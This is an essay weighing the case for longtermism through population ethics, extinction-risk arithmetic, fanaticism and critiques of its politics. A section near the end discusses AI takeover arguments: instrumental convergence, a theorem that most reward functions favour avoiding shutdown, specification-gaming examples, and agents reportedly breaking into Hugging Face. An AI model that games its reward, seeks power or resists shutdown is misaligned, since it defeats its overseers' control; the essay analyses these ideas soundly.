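The best-known objection to the total view is also Parfit's. Ten billion people with excellent lives, each with a welfare of 100, have a total welfare of one trillion. Two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, each with a welfare of 1, have a total of two trillion, so the total view ranks the second world higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* gives the general form, which is that for any such flourishing population, some much larger one with lives "barely worth living" would be better, other things being equal. Parfit found this "very hard to accept", as Venkatesh notes in *Repugnance and Perfection*, and most people react the same way.

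The conclusion seems even worse if the larger population includes everyone in the smaller one, because ten billion people then lose nearly everything good in their lives so that others can exist. In this version, the objection is partly about how much people would have to give up, under the total view, for others who need never have existed.

Setiya treats the repugnant conclusion as a reason to reject the total view and prefers neutrality. Richard Chappell, a philosopher sympathetic to utilitarianism, calls this a false choice in *Puzzles for Everyone*. He thinks a good theory should rank utopia above both the vast drab world and a barren rock. The total view gets only the second ranking right, and neutrality gets neither. Some intermediate theories might get both right, such as by giving each extra life less value as the population grows, or by counting only lives that are good enough.

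Chappell's point weakens the critics' case, since someone can find the repugnant conclusion absurd and still think that extinction would destroy something of immense value. But the intermediate theories don't necessarily yield the numbers longtermists need. If each additional life adds less value than the last, the total value may approach a ceiling, and a future of 10¹⁶ people might be worth only slightly more than one of 10¹².

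### Extinction on each view

Parfit ended his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. According to The New York Review of Books, he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

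The figures below show why people disagree. They use today's population of about eight billion and an estimate from *The New Moral Mathematics*, Setiya's review of William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. By that estimate, eight trillion more people will live if humanity survives another million years at a tenth of its current size.

| Step | Living people killed | Future lives lost |
|---|---|---|
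| From peace to a war that kills 99 per cent | 7.92 billion | Few, if the survivors recover |
| From that war to one that kills everyone | 80 million | 8 trillion |

On the total view, the second step is about a thousand times worse than the first, because almost all of the loss is people who never get to live. The first step is ninety-nine times worse than the second on a person-affecting view, and extinction is terrible mainly because it kills everyone alive. Setiya sides with the person-affecting view. City Journal's own review of MacAskill's book reports Setiya's argument that it is natural to regard killing 99 per cent of humanity as almost as bad as extinction. In a passage quoted there, he says that one should welcome a person's existence once they are born, but that it doesn't follow that their birth was an improvement to look forward to beforehand.

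Setiya also shows what follows from combining the total view with utilitarianism. A policy that cuts the risk of extinction by 0.0001 per cent saves eight million of those eight trillion lives in expectation, so a utilitarian should choose it over saving a million people today. He adds that most effective altruists are more restrained, because they respect other people's rights and apply the arithmetic only to what they give away. Against MacAskill, he argues that even this limited altruism relies on contested claims about population.

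It is hard to tell what people think about the unborn when a case also involves the deaths of living people, so philosophers look for cases where nobody dies. Roberts discusses one from Jonathan Glover. A pill would make everyone now alive as well off as possible but also infertile. Without the pill, existing people have a welfare of 8 each, and many later generations have 10. With it, existing people have 10 and there are no later generations. Taking the pill is a catastrophe on the total view but an improvement if only existing people count. McMahan thinks taking it would make things worse and infers that people who never exist must matter.

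Chappell's version in *Puzzles for Everyone* is more pointed. He says that neutrality lets a good enough party for the living make up for the end of all future life, and he asks readers who find this appealing to imagine that Cleopatra had held the party two thousand years ago. The example is powerful, but some of its force comes from feelings that have little to do with population ethics. A party is a frivolous reason for any serious choice. Readers also imagine losing the lives they already have, when in Cleopatra's case they would never have existed and so would have had nothing to lose. A commenter on the essay makes this second point and adds that some versions of neutrality do favour creating people when those already alive want it.

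Chappell also applies neutrality within a single life. He asks why adding good years to a life should have any value if adding good lives to the world has none. If those extra years had no value, an early death would be harmless. A person-affecting theorist can easily answer that the person who dies early exists and misses those years. The analogy works only for someone who already thinks a possible person can miss out in the same way.

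### What the living want from the future

Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, gives a different reason to care about humanity's survival that does not depend on the interests of the unborn. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) he asks readers to imagine that they will live a full life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also considers a world, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody dies early but no more children are born. In both cases he expects people would lose heart. Cancer research would seem pointless if a cure was decades away. Political reform might too, and perhaps even writing a novel or studying history.

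Scheffler concludes that much of what people value in their own lives depends on expecting others to live after them. If he is right, Glover's pill is harder to imagine as described, because the last generation could hardly have a welfare of 10 when many of its projects would have lost their point. A commenter on *Puzzles for Everyone* similarly observes that people who plant trees or build institutions often do so because they expect civilisation to continue.

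Someone who holds a person-affecting view can accept Scheffler's reasons, which probably explain why many people with no interest in utilitarianism are horrified by the idea of extinction. They are reasons to want humanity to continue, and they depend little on how many people will live. Long Now Boston, a group that encourages long-term thinking, printed a statement expressing the same attitude, that people should care about "the continuation of the human story", in which there is still injustice to correct and ignorance to overcome.

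On this argument, living people have a strong interest in having successors, but the argument can't support multiplying that interest by 10¹⁶. It also depends on what people happen to care about, so a generation content to be the last would have less reason of this kind to avoid being the last.

### Discounting later lives

Someone might accept that future people count and still favour pure time preference, which gives people less weight the later they live. A person-affecting view, by contrast, gives full weight to anyone who will exist, however far in the future. Economists usually discount money for different reasons, because it can earn interest and may be worth less to richer descendants.

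A discount rate of 1 per cent a year reduces the weight of a life 1,500 years from now by a factor of 1.01¹⁵⁰⁰, or about three million. A million people living then would therefore count for about a third of one person today.

The rate is just as drastic when applied to the whole future. If the population stays constant, the weights of all later years add up to 1 ÷ 0.01, so everything from next year on counts for as much as a hundred years at full weight. Bostrom's smaller estimate of future lives falls from 10¹⁶ to about 10⁹, and his project to cut extinction risk by one hundred-millionth is worth about ten lives instead of a hundred million.

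City Journal gives the usual argument against such a rate, extending Peter Singer's point about distance. If it is wrong to ignore a starving child because she lives in another country, it is hard to see why living in another century should matter. The rate also implies that a resident of Constantinople in the year 526 should have considered one death in the city worse than three million deaths in 2026, which nobody today would think was right.

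Some economists have defended giving later people less weight. *O Repugnance, Where Is Thy Sting?* cites Kenneth Arrow for a discount on future welfare, and Partha Dasgupta for a discount on the welfare of merely possible people. One motive for such a discount is that without it, a generation might have to save most of its income, because investments grow and a great many later generations would benefit from them. Another is that parents may favour their own children and governments their own citizens, so it seems odd to forbid a generation from giving some preference to its contemporaries.

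This is a reasonable defence of partiality, but it doesn't justify an annual discount rate. A stranger born 3,000 years from now is no more of a stranger than one born 1,500 years from now. Partiality supports something more like a fixed reduction for everyone outside one's own time, which barely weakens the longtermist argument. If each future person counts for a hundredth of a living one, Bostrom's project is still worth a million lives.

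Partiality works better as a limit on what morality can require. A generation might accept that the future has enormous value and still deny that it must give up most of what it has to secure that value. Greaves and MacAskill allow for something like this when they restrict their claim about duty to cases where the personal sacrifice is comparatively small.

### A small credence in the total view

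Longtermists can also reply that nobody should be certain which moral view is right. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord developed this argument in a 2017 paper on moral uncertainty. They propose treating moral theories like other uncertain hypotheses and weighting the stakes under each theory by one's credence in it. As the number of lives grows, the total view comes to dominate the result, even for someone who thinks it is probably false.

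Bostrom's project, for example, would cut extinction risk by one hundred-millionth. If only the eight billion people alive today count, that saves 80 lives in expectation. On the total view, it saves a hundred million. Someone with 1 per cent credence in the total view should count that as a million lives, still far more than 80. The total view's share falls to 80 only when their credence in it drops below about one in a million, which would take unusual confidence on a question that so divides philosophers. *It's Good To Create Happy People* mentions a future population of 10⁵². With that figure, even a credence of one in 10⁴⁰ would keep the total view's share above 80.

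That last number shows the problem with the argument. If a theory can determine what people should do even when they are almost certain that it is false, then the theory with the highest stakes will always decide. This is the same problem as fanaticism, except that the tiny probability is of a moral view being correct rather than of an event occurring. The method can also favour extinction. Suppose that one life in a thousand would be miserable in a future of 10¹⁶ people. On a strict version of the asymmetry, the ten trillion miserable lives count against that future and the happy lives count for nothing, so even a modest credence in the asymmetry gives a very strong reason not to bring it about. Whether the total view still outweighs this reason depends on how common miserable lives would be and how much credence each theory deserves.

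There is also a technical objection that multiplying by credences requires a common unit. The calculation above assumes that one life on the total view is worth the same as one life on a person-affecting view, but neither theory fixes that exchange rate. A person-affecting theorist could say that the death of someone who exists is a far more serious kind of loss than anything the total view recognises, and set the rate accordingly.

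Moral uncertainty still matters. Someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the total view is right can give future generations some extra weight without being fanatical, just as a homeowner can insure against fire. At that credence, a policy that cut the risk of extinction by a percentage point would deserve more support than its benefits to the living alone justify. How much more depends on how many future people there are likely to be and whether the policy would make a lasting difference to their chances.

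## Whether the large numbers survive scrutiny

Even if future people count in full, as the total view says, Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives assumes that humanity lasts a billion years. If humanity is likely to die out much sooner, preventing extinction this century secures far fewer lives, because something else may kill everyone in the next century or the one after.

### A constant risk of extinction

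David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, works out what this means in *High risk, low reward* (2023). For the sake of argument, he grants longtermists the total view and the instruction to maximise expected value. He begins with a simple model from Toby Ord, in which every century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r, and nothing of value happens after extinction.

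Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. A century adds value only if people get through it, so the future is worth

v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

The entire future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 per cent a century, and 999 if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks as they are. The chance of getting through the century rises by f × r. Getting through it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything later, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

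fr × v/r = fv.

The gain does not depend on the level of risk. If r is 20 per cent and f is 10 per cent, the risk falls by two percentage points and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is 0.02 × 5v = 0.1v. If r is only 2 per cent, the same proportional cut lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth fifty centuries, so the gain is again 0.1v. Even eliminating this century's risk gains no more than v.

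A high risk further lowers the value of reducing it when the reduction is measured in percentage points. Cutting the risk by one point is worth 0.5v if the risk is 2 per cent a century, but 0.05v if it is 20 per cent. Bostrom assumed a billion lives a century in his example of a project that cuts the risk by one hundred-millionth. If the risk stays at 20 per cent a century, surviving this century secures five billion lives on average, so the project saves 50 lives in expectation instead of a hundred million.

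A higher risk of extinction weakens the case for preventing it, as far as future generations are concerned, unless the danger later passes. People who warn of extinction usually assume the opposite. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds a similar effect in economics, where a higher risk of extinction leads a society to discount the future more and so weakens its incentive to invest in prevention. The paper's remedy is binding treaties and institutions that plan further ahead. Thorstad adds that his own argument does little against measures that are worth their cost for people alive today.

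### What would bring the large numbers back

Thorstad then changes the model's assumptions to see which matter. The table shows what a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth if that risk is 20 per cent. The figures in the two rows where risk falls immediately after this century come from applying his formula to cases he does not work out.

| Assumption | Gain |
|---|---|
| Risk and value are the same in every century | 0.1v |
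| The 10 per cent cut applies to every later century as well | 0.6v |
| The value of a century grows in proportion to time | 0.5v |
| It grows with the square of time | 4.5v |
| It grows with the cube of time | 60.5v |
| Risk falls to 0.1 per cent a century after ten centuries | 2.8v |
| Risk falls to 0.1 per cent a century after this one | 20v |
| Risk falls to one in ten million a century after this one | 200,000v |

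If the risk falls to 0.1 per cent after this century, raising the chance of survival this century by two percentage points adds the same amount to the chance of gaining about a thousand more centuries, which is worth 0.02 × 1,000v = 20v. That is two hundred times the gain under constant risk. The gain shrinks quickly if the dangerous period lasts longer. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. The one who will be safe after the weekend should put a great deal of effort into surviving it, while the one who has to last a year will almost certainly die whatever they do and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

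Growth in value is a partial exception. Value could be expected to grow with the cube of time if settlers spread through space in every direction, but the expansion would have to begin soon to help much. If value grew exponentially, with each century worth 25 per cent more than the last (only about 0.2 per cent a year), the sum would be infinite even at a risk of 20 per cent per century. Thorstad thinks nobody should expect such growth to continue indefinitely. World income per head, growing at 2.1 per cent a year, would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

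So unless the value of each century rises steeply for a very long time, the future can have astronomical value only if the time of perils hypothesis is true. According to this hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. For the future to last a billion years, the risk would have to be roughly one in ten million per century, which is two million times lower than 20 per cent.

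### Reasons to expect safety later

Sagan thought that humanity had become powerful faster than it had become wise, and that it would be safer once its wisdom caught up. Ord similarly hopes that civilisation will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad complains that neither explains how this would reduce the risk by so much. If a country with a twentieth of the world's people began to care about everyone, it would care about twenty times as many people, which is a large improvement but far short of a factor of two million.

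In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner used an economic model to argue that people spend a growing share of their income on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose. Risk rises at first and then falls towards zero, as some economists expect pollution to do as countries develop. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis. But in the model the danger comes from consumption, whereas most people who fear extinction fear new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from Earth can deflect them towards it. And the model assumes that societies spend what they should on safety, although each country would rather let others pay.

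Settling other planets would protect humanity from a single asteroid or supervolcano. But Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes this century at one in ten thousand, out of a total existential risk of one in six. A virus or hostile AI that could kill everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars too. Colonies light years apart would be safer, but that protection is many thousands of years away.

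These are good objections to particular arguments, but they don't show that risk will stay high. The constant-risk model has no better evidence behind it, since nobody knows how likely extinction will be in the year 12,000. Thorstad does have a more general reason for doubt. If technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology should make the future more dangerous, unless people learn to control it.

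### Whether aligned AI would end the danger

Many people who worry about AI expect it to provide that control. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to his work, treats this omission as a serious gap in his argument. Nuclear war can happen in any year as long as the weapons exist, but superintelligence can arrive only once. If people survive its arrival, or if such a machine turns out to be impossible, much of the risk from AI is gone. A benign system with a permanent advantage over every rival might also suppress the other risks. The reply suggests a probability of 5 or 10 per cent that something, whether AI or not, will make humanity safe in the long run.

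*Charting the precipice*, a report by David Bernard for Rethink Priorities, a research group close to effective altruism, splits this hope into eighteen premises. The AI would have to be able to prevent engineered pandemics, supervolcanic eruptions and wars between great powers. It would also have to stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, keep its values through many upgrades, and avoid being controlled by people who would misuse it. Some of this might require more surveillance than people would accept. Other premises concern whether the future would be good, given how badly people might treat animals or digital minds.

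If the premises were independent and each had a 75 per cent chance of being true, the probability that all eighteen hold would be 0.56 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it would be about four in a million. Bernard warns against taking these figures literally, because some premises may be unnecessary and many are correlated. For example, an AI system that could prevent pandemics could probably also stop its rivals. But his list does show how much else has to go right for an AI that does what its builders want to lead to millions of years of safety.

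The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger is the power superintelligence will confer, including easier access to dangerous technologies, whether or not a machine ever escapes control. If he is right, an obedient AI could prolong the time of perils by helping anyone who wanted a weapon.

### Three mistakes in the arithmetic

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad examines how longtermists reach particular figures.

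David Thorstad argues that longtermists such as Bostrom confuse cumulative risk with the risk in a given period. Bostrom treats a reduction of one in a hundred million in the total risk over a billion years as tiny. But if every century carries the same risk, for humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving that long, the risk per century must be just under two in a million. That is around a hundred thousand times lower than many longtermists believe the risk to be now, and people today have little control over what happens in the year one million. Bostrom's multiplication would still be right if later centuries were almost free of danger, so this criticism depends on rejecting the "time of perils" hypothesis, which says that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level.

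Longtermists also ignore background risk, the danger from everything a project doesn't address. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 what the world would gain by spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent. In their most favourable model, saving a year of life costs between $0.125 and $5. Thorstad puts the cost at $50 to $200 if humanity faces a total risk of 20 per cent a century. The cost is $250 to $1,000 if the spending reduces only this century's biological risk. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100. In Millett and Snyder-Beattie's two less favourable models, the cost rises to at least $35,000.

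The remaining mistake is assuming that people will fill whatever space they have. William MacAskill imagines five million more groups of ten billion people. Demographers expect the population to peak this century, then shrink, because birth rates keep falling below two children per woman. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the rate settles at about 1.66, only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born. If the number is thirty billion, Bostrom's project would save 300 lives.

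Assumptions about population affect the result even in very optimistic scenarios. The philosopher Christian Tarsney models the case for longtermism by supposing that people begin settling the stars within a thousand years, at a tenth of the speed of light. In his model, spending $1 million on preventing extinction in the meantime does more good than buying 10,000 years of healthy life now if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.3 per cent a century. Thorstad adds that settlers would need perhaps a thousand years to fill a planet before moving on. With that delay, the risk has to be below about 0.15 per cent a century, and at Tarsney's threshold spending on health does five hundred times as much good as preventing extinction.

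Longtermists might reply that groups with large families will come to make up most of the population, or that machines will make it easier to raise children. Thorstad doubts both. Birth rates are falling in the most fertile groups too, and washing machines and shorter working hours have not stopped the decline. Still, a recovery can't be ruled out by projecting a few decades of data over thousands of years. Thorstad also concedes that digital minds could behave differently, since people could program them to multiply.

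### A small chance of a very long future

The main reply to Thorstad rests on this kind of uncertainty. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that showing that a long future is improbable hardly lowers its expected value. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure of Thorstad's constant-risk model and gives a 1 per cent chance that risk will fall to one in ten million a century. A 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is then worth about 2,000v. Their credence in lasting safety would have to fall to about one in 200,000 before the cut was worth only a single century's value. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes the same point more generally. The large numbers cancel out only if the probability of a future falls as fast as its value rises, and it is hard to be confident that it does.

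The fall in risk can also be gradual. A commenter on *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* observes that risk need only decline in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of the century. If the risk is 20 per cent this century, 2 per cent in the tenth and 0.2 per cent in the hundredth, humanity has about a 3 per cent chance of lasting a billion years. The same 10 per cent cut is then worth more than 10,000v.

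Thorstad calls this type of reply the "nontrivial probability gambit". In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, on his blog Reflective Altruism, he says that it does not directly contest his claim that the evidence is insufficient. He is right that a hypothesis does not deserve a 1 per cent credence just because someone can describe it. But a credence below one in 200,000 also needs support, and his objections to Sagan and Aschenbrenner don't justify one that low. Chappell seems to have the stronger argument here, but the case for the large numbers now depends on a scenario that its own defenders may think improbable.

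### Fanaticism

How troubling that is depends on how small the probabilities are. A 1 per cent chance of lasting safety is not tiny, but the chance that a particular act matters is much smaller. If lasting safety has a probability of 1 per cent and a major programme cuts this century's risk by two percentage points, the programme has a 1 in 5,000 chance of securing the long future. A donor who pays for a millionth of the programme has a chance of about 1 in 5 billion.

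Philosophers test such reasoning with a case called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save an enormous number of lives in return. However unlikely this is, he can promise to save so many lives that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Chappell is inclined to say that the more astronomical the promise, the less probable one should consider it, so raising the number never justifies handing over the wallet. He thinks extinction is different because the stakes are far more credible.

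Hayden Wilkinson argues that fanaticism is harder to reject than it looks. His argument starts with saving a thousand people for certain. A 99 per cent chance of saving a billion would surely be better. Most people would also accept a slightly lower chance of saving vastly more than a billion, and so on. If each step cuts the probability by 1 per cent of its current value, it falls to one in a trillion after about 2,750 steps. Someone who rejects the final gamble must either say that one of these small steps was a mistake, however many more lives it offered, or deny that "better than" carries over from step to step.

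Other philosophers accept that drawback. Bradley Monton proposes ignoring probabilities below some threshold. This justifies refusing the mugger, but it gives odd results when many people contribute to one project. Each donor's chance of making a difference might be below the threshold even though the project's chance of success is well above it, and then nobody has a reason to give. Tarsney proposes a weaker rule than maximising expected value. It rules out an option only if an alternative gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Because the world is already very uncertain, this rule often agrees with expected value, but it allows people to refuse gambles with extremely small probabilities. It may give little guidance in the cases in between, where much of the dispute over longtermism lies.

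### Effects nobody can foresee

So far the argument has assumed that people know which acts reduce the risk. Critics doubt this because the effects of any act spread unpredictably. For example, a driver might run over the future founder of a world government, or her chief opponent, and that government could have been good or bad.

Greaves distinguished two problems in a 2016 paper on what philosophers call cluelessness. Helping someone across the road slightly changes when many people meet and have children, so it could lead to a tyrant's birth or prevent one. We have no reason to think either is more likely, and she thinks we can ignore such effects. Cases are harder when there are reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria may change population growth and economic development for generations, and it is debatable whether each effect is good. Andreas Mogensen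 has argued that, if we care about all the effects, this makes it unclear whether even a leading malaria charity does more good than one that grants wishes to sick children.

Many longtermists think that preventing extinction avoids the problem, since it only requires the future to be worth having. But efforts to prevent extinction can backfire. Nielsen thinks much alignment research speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities, in which case funding it may raise the risk. Thorstad adds that if earlier calculations left out three important factors, later ones probably leave out others. Chappell appeals to the small chance that the future is much longer than expected, which can only raise the stakes. That is less helpful here, because even a small chance that a policy does harm can change whether one should adopt it.

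Tarsney includes some of this unpredictability in his model. He assumes that the effect of saving humanity lasts only until some later event cancels it, and he treats the annual chance of such an event as unknown. Low values for that chance contribute most to the expected value, because settled space keeps growing for as long as the effect lasts. He concludes that longtermism holds up if one simply maximises expected value, but that on some plausible assumptions this result depends on tiny probabilities.

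The size of the future does not by itself make preventing extinction the priority, either. According to Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, many other interventions rival preventing existential catastrophe in expected value, even under strong longtermism.

### Doubts about the danger from AI

Longtermists usually name AI as the greatest existential risk, so doubts about that risk affect their wider case. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines instrumental convergence, the thesis behind Bostrom's account of an AI takeover.

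Thorstad says the argument moves between three different claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the last, which he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", describes an existential catastrophe. Money, for example, would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

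Researchers often support the idea with examples of AI systems that learned the wrong goal. A system trained to stack a red block on a blue one earned its reward by turning the red block on its end. An agent trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad replies that these systems were very simple and that language models understand far more about what people want. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds.

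That is weak evidence, since a model's answer to a question may be a poor guide to what an agent does when working towards a goal. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did seek power, but not on a catastrophic scale, so the incident supports Thorstad's second claim much more than his third.

Thorstad also considers a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards to the situations an agent could reach, the agent does best by keeping its options open. Shutdown leaves no options, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. Thorstad objects that "most" here means most ways of shuffling the rewards among the outcomes. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but his upbringing was unlikely to produce that swap. Similarly, a machine's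 values aren't set at random in training. He admits that the theorem's model contains no training. It therefore can't show whether bad values are likely or unlikely.

The paper therefore challenges two leading arguments for expecting catastrophe without showing that catastrophe is improbable. How much this matters to longtermism depends on how many future lives are at stake. In Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, $100 spent on AI safety saves 100 lives, compared with 0.025 for malaria nets. Thorstad calculates that a constant risk of 20 per cent a century reduces their estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives to 4 × 10¹⁰, which lowers the AI figure to 0.04. Halving the assumed chance of an AI catastrophe would then make the nets more effective. With a constant risk of 1 per cent, AI safety saves about one life per $100, and the assumed chance would have to fall about fortyfold for the nets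 to match it.

Doubt about AI risk also helps longtermism in two ways. First, by Ord's estimates, removing the risk from AI would lower this century's total existential risk from one in six to about one in fifteen. If the risk stayed the same every century, the expected future would grow from five centuries to fourteen, so preventing pandemics or nuclear war would be worth more. Second, if Thorstad is right that capable models tend to understand and respect moral reasons, a powerful AI that protects humanity becomes more likely. Critics who use his paper against longtermism then need another reason to deny that AI could end the time of perils, such as doubt that any system could keep humanity safe for millions of years.

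## Whether the premise excuses harm to people alive now

Some critics worry more about what people who believe the numbers might do than about whether the numbers are right. If 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, someone who simply adds up lives should be willing to kill a billion people for any cut in extinction risk larger than one hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. Thorstad's doubts about the numbers also affect this calculation. If the risk stays at 20 per cent a century and each century contains a billion lives, killing a billion people would have to remove all of this century's risk to break even.

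### What critics fear

The philosopher Alice Crary argues in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) that once trillions of future people are at stake, preventing extinction seems to justify "almost any means", including steps that kill millions in the near term. She grants that some longtermists actively oppose such measures, but says they offer "frighteningly few safeguards" against reasoning like a dictator. In an April 2026 lecture, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, she said that some people think a posthuman future is important enough to justify mass suffering and death now. She added that this logic gives AI companies an excuse for the harm they do, and quoted Elon Musk's remark that his businesses "are philanthropy".

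A company can use the premise to excuse present harm only by leaving out half of Bostrom's argument. He put safety far ahead of speed, which gives little reason to build dangerous machines quickly. But executives can still quote only the half that suits them, and Crary is right that the promise of a glorious future is a convenient response to complaints about present harm.

Most choices longtermists face are about whom to help, and a donor who funds AI safety instead of malaria nets does no more harm than one who funds an opera house. An argument for leaving people unhelped also need not assume vast future populations. Moller (2006) sets out an argument for delaying aid that assumes only that future deaths matter as much as present ones, that poor people will still need help later, that saving a life will get cheaper, and that money can grow in the meantime. If a donor's money doubles before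 they give it away, they can save at least twice as many people by letting some die now. Moller aims to explain this argument rather than vindicate it. The accusation that longtermism excuses killing or fraud is far more serious, and critics usually support it with a few passages from longtermists' own work.

### The passages critics cite

In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), Nick Beckstead wrote that it now seemed more plausible to him that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country. His reason was that rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more, so a life saved there has larger effects on later generations. He had also come to give less weight to the suffering of animals on factory farms, because he thought ending it would do little to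 shape the far future.

Beckstead says early in the thesis that by "important" he means only good or bad consequences for the world, and he sets aside questions of justice and of how much the present generation must sacrifice. Other things are also far from equal. According to *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), Amia Srinivasan's review of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill estimated that a pound does about a hundred times as much good in a poor country as in a rich one. On that estimate, saving a life in a rich country would need to do roughly a hundred times as much good overall before a donor should prefer it. In a later note, which Crary reports, Beckstead denied that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and said that public health should generally put worse-off countries first.

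Crary fairly replies that he never disavowed the reasoning. The context shows that he was not telling donors to abandon the poor. But his argument makes helping them first depend on an estimate of economic side effects, which someone who thinks everyone has an equal claim to rescue doesn't need. And a theory that counts trillions of lives can't rule out a ratio of a thousand to one.

In another passage, Bostrom classes world wars as "endurable". Cremer and Kemp (2024) say in *Democratising Risk* that his framework gives such disasters comparatively little moral weight because they have not changed humanity's long-term fate. In a 2021 Current Affairs essay, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, Torres says that longtermists "trivialize past atrocities", including the Holocaust, and give themselves a "moral excuse" to minimise similar ones in future.

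Bostrom did not deny the horror of these disasters, and a person can consistently think that a war was monstrous and that humanity survived it. The classification becomes dangerous when someone uses it to decide which disasters to prevent. Cremer and Kemp also doubt that anyone can classify disasters this way reliably. Economists struggle to forecast a country's output a year ahead, so nobody can know whether a plague killing a tenth of humanity would leave the next million years unchanged.

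Critics also cite "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), in which Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Sooner or later someone may draw a black ball, a technology such as an easy way for anyone to destroy a city. He argues that civilisation could then protect itself only with much stronger global government and policing, which might include watching everyone all the time. Cremer and Kemp warn that an authoritarian state could take over such a system. Bostrom leaves open whether any such technology is there to be found. He counts the death of 15 per cent of the world's population as enough for devastation, so his case for these measures doesn't depend on people who may never be born.

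### Who gets to decide

Srinivasan wrote her review before most people had heard of longtermism, but part of it concerns existential risk. She complains that effective altruists ask what one person should do with their money or career while everything else carries on as usual, and so say little about debt, trade or the exploitation of labour. In her view the movement doesn't try to understand power, "except to better align itself with it". She was also struck that talk of existential risk dominated a 2015 conference at Google's headquarters, where the favoured remedy was more money for AI research. The probabilities of such risks are so uncertain that people can easily arrive at the answer they want when they calculate what to fund.

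Srinivasan concedes that nothing in principle stops an effective altruist from supporting a revolution, if the calculation came out in its favour. Crary disagrees, arguing that people who assess the world from such an abstract standpoint can't recognise injustices that make sense only if you know their history. That seems too strong, because someone estimating the effects of a policy can read history too. It is harder to answer Srinivasan's more practical point that somebody has to choose the figures, and that in this field rich people in the technology industry often pay those who do.

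In *Long-termism*, an essay for the Carnegie Council (2022), Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach ask who should sacrifice for the future, when, and who decides. They imagine governments spending a quarter of all human resources on asteroid defence, and ordering universities and factories to help. The threat is real, but that doesn't settle how much people should give up to counter it or who may order them to.

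Cremer and Kemp develop this objection in the most detail. Both worked in the field when they released the first version of their paper in December 2021, Cremer at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge. They argue that the leading approach to existential risk combines strong longtermism, total utilitarianism and transhumanism, and that few people hold even one of these views. In a survey they cite, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified as consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. Total utilitarians are a small part of that group.

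These values affect what counts as a risk. Bostrom's typology would class a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technological progress as an existential catastrophe, the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. This would astonish most people, so a government that takes advice on existential risk may also be adopting an ideal its citizens don't share.

Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be true, but they object to a small group choosing which risks everyone runs, particularly when experts disagree so much about ethics. They propose studying the causes of extinction separately from the question of what a good future would be, and letting citizens deliberate about which risks to accept. Under this proposal, voters may neglect people who are not yet born, but that doesn't entitle researchers or donors to decide on their own. A country could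 appoint someone to speak for future generations and still let its legislature decide.

### Whether moral limits hold at these stakes

Longtermists reply that caring about the future doesn't permit people to do whatever would help it. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill says that calculations in favour of harming people for the greater good are almost never correct in practice, and that such harm is plausibly wrong even when it would bring about the best outcome. Greaves and MacAskill do not assume consequentialism, and they argue separately for their claim about duty. Someone can believe both that the far future matters most and that stealing for its sake is wrong.

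This shows that longtermism is compatible with moral limits on harming people, but not that those limits would prevent the harm. Few philosophers think such limits are absolute. Many would say that it is wrong to kill one person to save five, but permissible to kill one to save a million. If an expected future life counts as much as a present one, future lives would almost always outweigh such a limit. On Bostrom's smaller estimate, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point saves 10¹⁴ expected lives, a hundred million times the million in that example.

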